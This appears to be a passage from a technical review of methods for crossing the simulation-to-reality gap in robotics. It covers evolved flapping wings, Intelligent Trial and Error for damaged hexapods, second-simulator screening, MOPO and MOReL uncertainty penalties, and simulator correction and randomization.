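In *Sim2real gap is non-monotonic with robot complexity*, Rosser, Kok and colleagues (2019) adopted the disparity measure for a problem where the machine's shape changes and the controller stays the same. They evolved wings to produce a lot of lift with little power and torque. Their simulator treats a wing as a row of flat blades joined by elastic hinges. It leaves out wake capture, the effect of a wing meeting air disturbed by its previous stroke.

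After the search, they built 13 of the evolved wings and three designed by hand. A wing weighed about a gram, cost a dollar in materials and took two hours to assemble. A test rig flapped each one five times per second and measured its lift.

Their version of disparity keeps the sign:

disparity = (real lift − simulated lift) / highest simulated lift of any wing

A positive value means that the real wing did better than predicted, which the original measure can't show. The table shows five of the evolved wings and the best one designed by hand:

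| Wing | Simulated lift (g) | Real lift (g) | Signed disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EV-C | 2.9 | 10.1 | +0.52 |
| EV-A | 3.4 | 7.3 | +0.28 |
| EV-G | 8.0 | 7.2 | −0.06 |
| Best hand-designed wing | 3.8 | 6.4 | +0.19 |
| EV-M | 13.9 | 4.4 | −0.68 |
| EV-H | 12.3 | 2.3 | −0.72 |

The wing with the most real lift, EV-C, had the lowest simulated lift of all 13 evolved wings. Across those 13, simulated and real lift have a correlation of about −0.6, so choosing a wing by its simulated lift would have been worse than choosing at random.

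These figures can also be used to test the transferability approach's selection rule with exact disparities. Suppose a user rejects every evolved wing whose disparity is larger than 0.1 in either direction, then takes the one with the highest simulated lift. The rule selects EV-G, which produces 7.2 g on the rig. Selecting on simulated lift alone gives EV-M, which produces 4.4 g. The rule therefore avoids the simulator's worst mistakes, but it also rejects EV-C, which produces 10.1 g. Koos, Mouret and Doncieux had considered such a case unlikely with a sensible simulator. Rosser and colleagues think it happened here because the simulator lacked an effect that helps some wings.

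They set out to learn how disparity changes with a wing's complexity, which they defined by its span and number of blades. They report disparities within ±0.2 up to a complexity of about 0.6 on a scale that ends at 1, although EV-A and EV-C, at 0.46 and 0.54, are outside that range. Above a complexity of 0.7, every wing produced less lift than predicted, usually far less.

*Reality-assisted evolution of soft robots through large-scale physical experimentation* presents Rosser and colleagues' wing study alongside the transferability approach, but in that study the disparity between simulation and reality did not influence which wings evolved. Rosser and colleagues left that for later work, in which they proposed to exclude the designs around each poor transfer and to base the width of the excluded region on the wing's complexity.

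### Searching on real performance

The inventors' group was meanwhile moving away from disparity as an objective. *Robots that can adapt like animals* (Cully, Clune and colleagues, 2014), published in *Nature* in 2015, introduced the Intelligent Trial and Error algorithm, which Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis describe as using "the same intuition but a different process".

In the first of two stages, before the robot goes into service, an algorithm called MAP-Elites fills a map with simulated gaits. For the hexapod, the map has six dimensions, one for the share of time that each leg touches the ground. Rounding each share to one of five values gives 15,625 cells, and each cell keeps only the fastest gait found for it. MAP-Elites repeatedly picks a stored gait, changes it at random, simulates the result and stores it if its cell is empty or holds a slower gait. After 40 million simulations, the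 map holds about 13,000 gaits.

The second stage begins when the robot notices that it has slowed down. It tries a promising gait from the map, measures its speed and revises its predictions for similar gaits. The prediction for gait x is

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − p)

Here P(x) is the gait's speed in simulation, m lists the speeds measured on the robot so far, and p lists the simulated speeds of the same gaits, so m − p is a signed disparity. The terms k and K contain the similarities between gaits, which determine how much of each difference carries over to x. This interpolation method, Gaussian process regression, also estimates how uncertain each prediction is.

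For example, suppose the fastest gait in the map is predicted to reach 0.40 m/s, but the damaged robot manages only 0.10. With the settings used for the hexapod, the predicted speed of a gait at a behavioral distance of 0.2 from the one it tried drops by about 0.25 m/s, from 0.38 to 0.13. The prediction for a very different gait, at a distance of 0.8, drops by only 0.04, from 0.35 to 0.31. The robot tries that gait next. If it reaches 0.30 m/s, the search can stop, because the robot accepts a gait once it achieves 90 percent of the best speed still predicted for any gait in the map.

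T-Resilience would use the first trial similarly, to avoid gaits like the one that failed. But when the robot does better than predicted, T-Resilience counts the difference as disparity, whereas Intelligent Trial and Error raises its predictions for similar gaits and looks for more of them.

The reasons Cully and colleagues give concern speed, and they do not argue that disparity was the wrong objective. Learning algorithms that start without knowledge take hours unless they tune only a few parameters, whereas an injured animal already knows a great deal about what its body can do. In *Creative Adaptation through Learning*, the slides for his doctoral thesis, Cully (2017) splits the work between a long creative process and a quick adaptation. T-Resilience evolves its gaits after the damage, while the robot waits. Building a map takes two weeks on a 16-core computer, but only has to happen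 once for each robot design. Cully kept the older hypothesis that some behaviors work about equally well on the intact and the damaged robot.

### What the change achieved

The intact hexapod needed a median of 3 trials and 24 seconds to find a good gait. With damage, it needed 8 trials and 66 seconds, compared with 25 trials and about 19 minutes for T-Resilience. The gaits were about as fast or faster. The T-Resilience speeds below are the median distances divided by three seconds:

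| Condition | T-Resilience (m/s) | Intelligent Trial and Error (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.25 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| One middle leg missing | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The comparison is rough. Cully and colleagues cite T-Resilience among the earlier algorithms that theirs outperforms, but they did not run the two side by side. The newer controller has 36 parameters instead of 24, and the damaged legs were not always the same ones. These differences cannot easily explain such a large saving in trials, but the speeds alone are not enough to conclude that one method finds better gaits.

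They tested what each part of the new method contributes, using a simulated hexapod that had lost a leg. After 17 trials, the full algorithm reached 0.26 m/s. Picking gaits from the map at random and keeping the best, which requires no surrogate, reached 0.21. A search that used the map but ignored its predicted speeds reached 0.20, and the same kind of search without the map reached 0.04. The T-Resilience experiments had no random-picking baseline, and its strong result here adds to the doubt about how much the surrogate in those experiments contributed.

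The newer method also handles falls better. When the robot flips over, its camera system may report a walk of several meters forward or backward, but the program records a distance of zero instead. The search then avoids similar gaits, whereas T-Resilience discarded such trials.

The map is also the method's weak point, because the robot can't find a behavior that the map doesn't contain. Cully and colleagues damaged a robot arm in 14 ways and had it try to drop a ball into a bin. It succeeded in every run with 12 types of damage, but in only 60 and 80 percent of runs with the other two, because the movements it needed were outside the map. *A Study of the Efficacy of Generative Flow Networks for Robotics* (2025) makes a similar objection, that the hexapod's map was computed for one robot and may not cover every change in the robot's surroundings.

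Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis report a further step, in which a damaged hexapod plans a route from a repertoire of short movements, corrects its predictions after each movement and plans again. TBR-Evolution used hardware trials while building such a repertoire. The newer repertoire comes entirely from simulation of the intact robot, so the robot does all its learning about what transfers during the mission.

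### A second simulator as the warning

Other researchers looked for ways to predict, without using a robot, which behaviors might work only in simulation. *Bridging the Reality Gap* (Eaton, 2016) lists the transferability approach as one of eleven existing remedies and proposes another. Eaton evolved ball kicks for Nao, a 58 cm humanoid, in one simulator and then replayed them in a second with a different physics engine.

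To check whether the second simulator could predict how kicks would perform on the robot, he tested ten kicks from a single run, all with similar high scores in the first simulator. Five had been stable in the second simulator, and four of those were stable on the robot. Of the five that had been unstable at least once, none was fully stable on the robot, though one still kicked the ball effectively. If the second simulator had no predictive value, all four kicks that were stable on the robot would be among the five it rated stable only about once in 42 times.

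This is better than the 54 percent accuracy Ligot and Birattari later found when they used a second simulator to compare pairs of controllers for robot swarms. But Eaton asked an easier question, since falling over is a gross failure that two physics engines may well both predict. His sample was also tiny, and he ran the kicks more slowly on the robot to protect it. He used the second simulator only to screen finished kicks, so, unlike predicted disparity, it did not influence evolution.

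### Penalizing uncertainty in a learned model

Mouret and Chatzilygeroudis wanted simulators that estimate their own confidence. They note that their group had already built something like this by learning a model of a robot's dynamics from scratch. Such a model predicts the robot's next state from its current state and the motor command, and a probabilistic one also estimates the error in its predictions. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018), which Mouret coauthored, argues that searching for a controller under an uncertain model amounts to searching for one that performs well under many possible dynamics.

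In 2020, two reinforcement learning methods, MOPO (Yu, Thomas and colleagues) and MOReL (Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues), turned that uncertainty into an explicit penalty. Both address offline reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy, the equivalent of a controller, from recorded data without trying anything new. The program can fit a model to the data and practice in it, but the policy then tends to drift toward situations where the model overestimates how well the policy performs. This is the same problem as the reality gap, but with a learned model instead of a physics engine.

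MOPO changes the reward for taking action a in state s:

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ · u(s, a)

Here r is the ordinary reward, u is the model's estimated error, and λ sets how cautious the policy is. To get u, MOPO trains several neural networks on the same data. Each predicts the next state along with a margin of error, and u is the largest of these margins. With λ = 2, an action with a reward of 1.0 and an uncertainty of 0.1 is worth 0.8. An action with a higher reward of 1.5 but an uncertainty of 0.6 is worth only 0.3.

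MOReL uses a hard boundary instead. If its networks' predictions of the next state differ by more than a threshold, the simulated episode ends with a large penalty, so the policy learns to stay where the data support the model.

The formula looks like the weighted penalty that Koos and his coauthors avoided by using a Pareto front, and it serves the same purpose. But the similarity doesn't show that MOPO's penalty came from their work, and the two penalties rest on different evidence. Disparity starts from trials in which someone runs a controller on the robot and compares the result with the simulation. MOPO's u comes from the learned models. If all the recordings show a robot walking slowly, the networks may extrapolate to fast walking in the same wrong way and produce a low uncertainty estimate, whereas a single hardware trial would reveal the error.

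The learned penalty applies to every step, so it can penalize one bad landing in an otherwise reliable walk, whereas disparity gives the whole walk a single score. It also needs no new trials. But it depends on an estimate of error, which a standard physics engine doesn't provide. That was the original reason for learning the engine's limits from the robot.

### Correcting and randomizing the simulator

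Another line of work uses robot data to correct the simulation's predictions. The 2018 survey describes Black-DROPS with GP-MI, which adjusts a simulator's parameters, such as the lengths of a robot's limbs, while learning a correction for the remaining error. The correction has the same form as the one in Intelligent Trial and Error, but it applies to each step of the motion instead of the final speed. With this method, a damaged hexapod learned to walk after less than a minute of movement and did better than with Intelligent Trial and Error. According to the survey, the main obstacle to such methods is computation.

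More recent work applies corrections to much larger controllers. In *ASAP* (2025), He, Gao and colleagues trained a humanoid's controller in simulation to imitate agile human movements, then recorded the real robot attempting them. They used the recordings to train a neural network to alter each motor command so that the simulated robot would move as the real one had. They then continued training the controller in the corrected simulator. ASAP uses movements that come out differently on the real robot as training data, whereas Koos and his coauthors would have avoided them.

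Both uses of robot data compete with randomized simulation, which can train a policy without any. The 2018 survey describes a robot arm that learned to pick up objects and put them in a basket from a million simulated trajectories with varied lighting, textures and targets. It then succeeded in every real test. Randomization also suits large neural networks, which need far more practice than a real robot could provide. According to the survey, however, a robot trained this way has no way to improve its policy if it fails in the real world.

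Far fewer researchers use the transferability approach than randomization. The 2018 survey has only a short section on it, and the three successes listed there are the inventors' own maze robot, quadruped and hexapod.
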